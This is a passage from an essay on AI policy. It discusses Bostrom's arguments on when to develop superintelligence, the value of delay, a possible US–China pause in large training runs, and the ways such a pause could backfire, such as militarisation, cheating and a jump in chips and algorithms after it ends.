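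The answer changes if the aim is to protect humanity's future as well as the people now alive. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse this too but set it aside. He summarises a simple model by Binder, in which waiting is worthwhile as long as safety improves faster than other dangers accumulate. In the example, waiting raises the chance of success from 80% to 88%, a proportional gain of about 1% a year. The delay is therefore worthwhile unless other dangers would reduce humanity's prospects by nearly 1% a year. A 2% yearly risk of war would cause that much expected loss only if a war cut those prospects in half.

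### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom favours reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Researchers could then study the finished system instead of guessing about it, and he expects safety progress to be fastest in the first weeks or months. But rivalry makes this the hardest time to stop, because developers are closest to winning. Bostrom says the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so it could not pause for long alone. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

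Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could do harm. A government might exempt national security work and so push AI development from companies into the military. He thinks this could lead to more destructive uses, less democratic oversight, a greater risk of a coup and perhaps less competent safety work. Development might also move to less cooperative countries. States that agreed to stop might cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. Even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify the competition.

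The military exemption is a serious problem for a pause by one government, which would be reluctant to bind its own armed forces while its rivals continued. The problem is smaller for a pause by a single company, or for a treaty that covers military projects and has effective inspection. The military can also take greater control of AI without a pause. The Pentagon tried to remove Anthropic's limits when no pause was in place, and a war would give it more leverage.

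Bostrom's worry that a premature pause would discredit later ones has some merit, but biology offers a partial counterexample. The dangers that led to the recombinant DNA pause of 1974 turned out to be small, yet influenza researchers agreed to another pause in 2012.

He also worries that chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause and cause a sudden jump when it ended. A treaty could limit chip production, but algorithmic research is much harder to police. A war over Taiwan could have similar effects without anyone choosing a pause. Civilian projects would stall while the armed forces took the available chips, and researchers would keep improving their algorithms. Once the factories reopened, developers could run the improved algorithms on a new supply of chips. By then, the two governments would probably trust each other even less than before the war.
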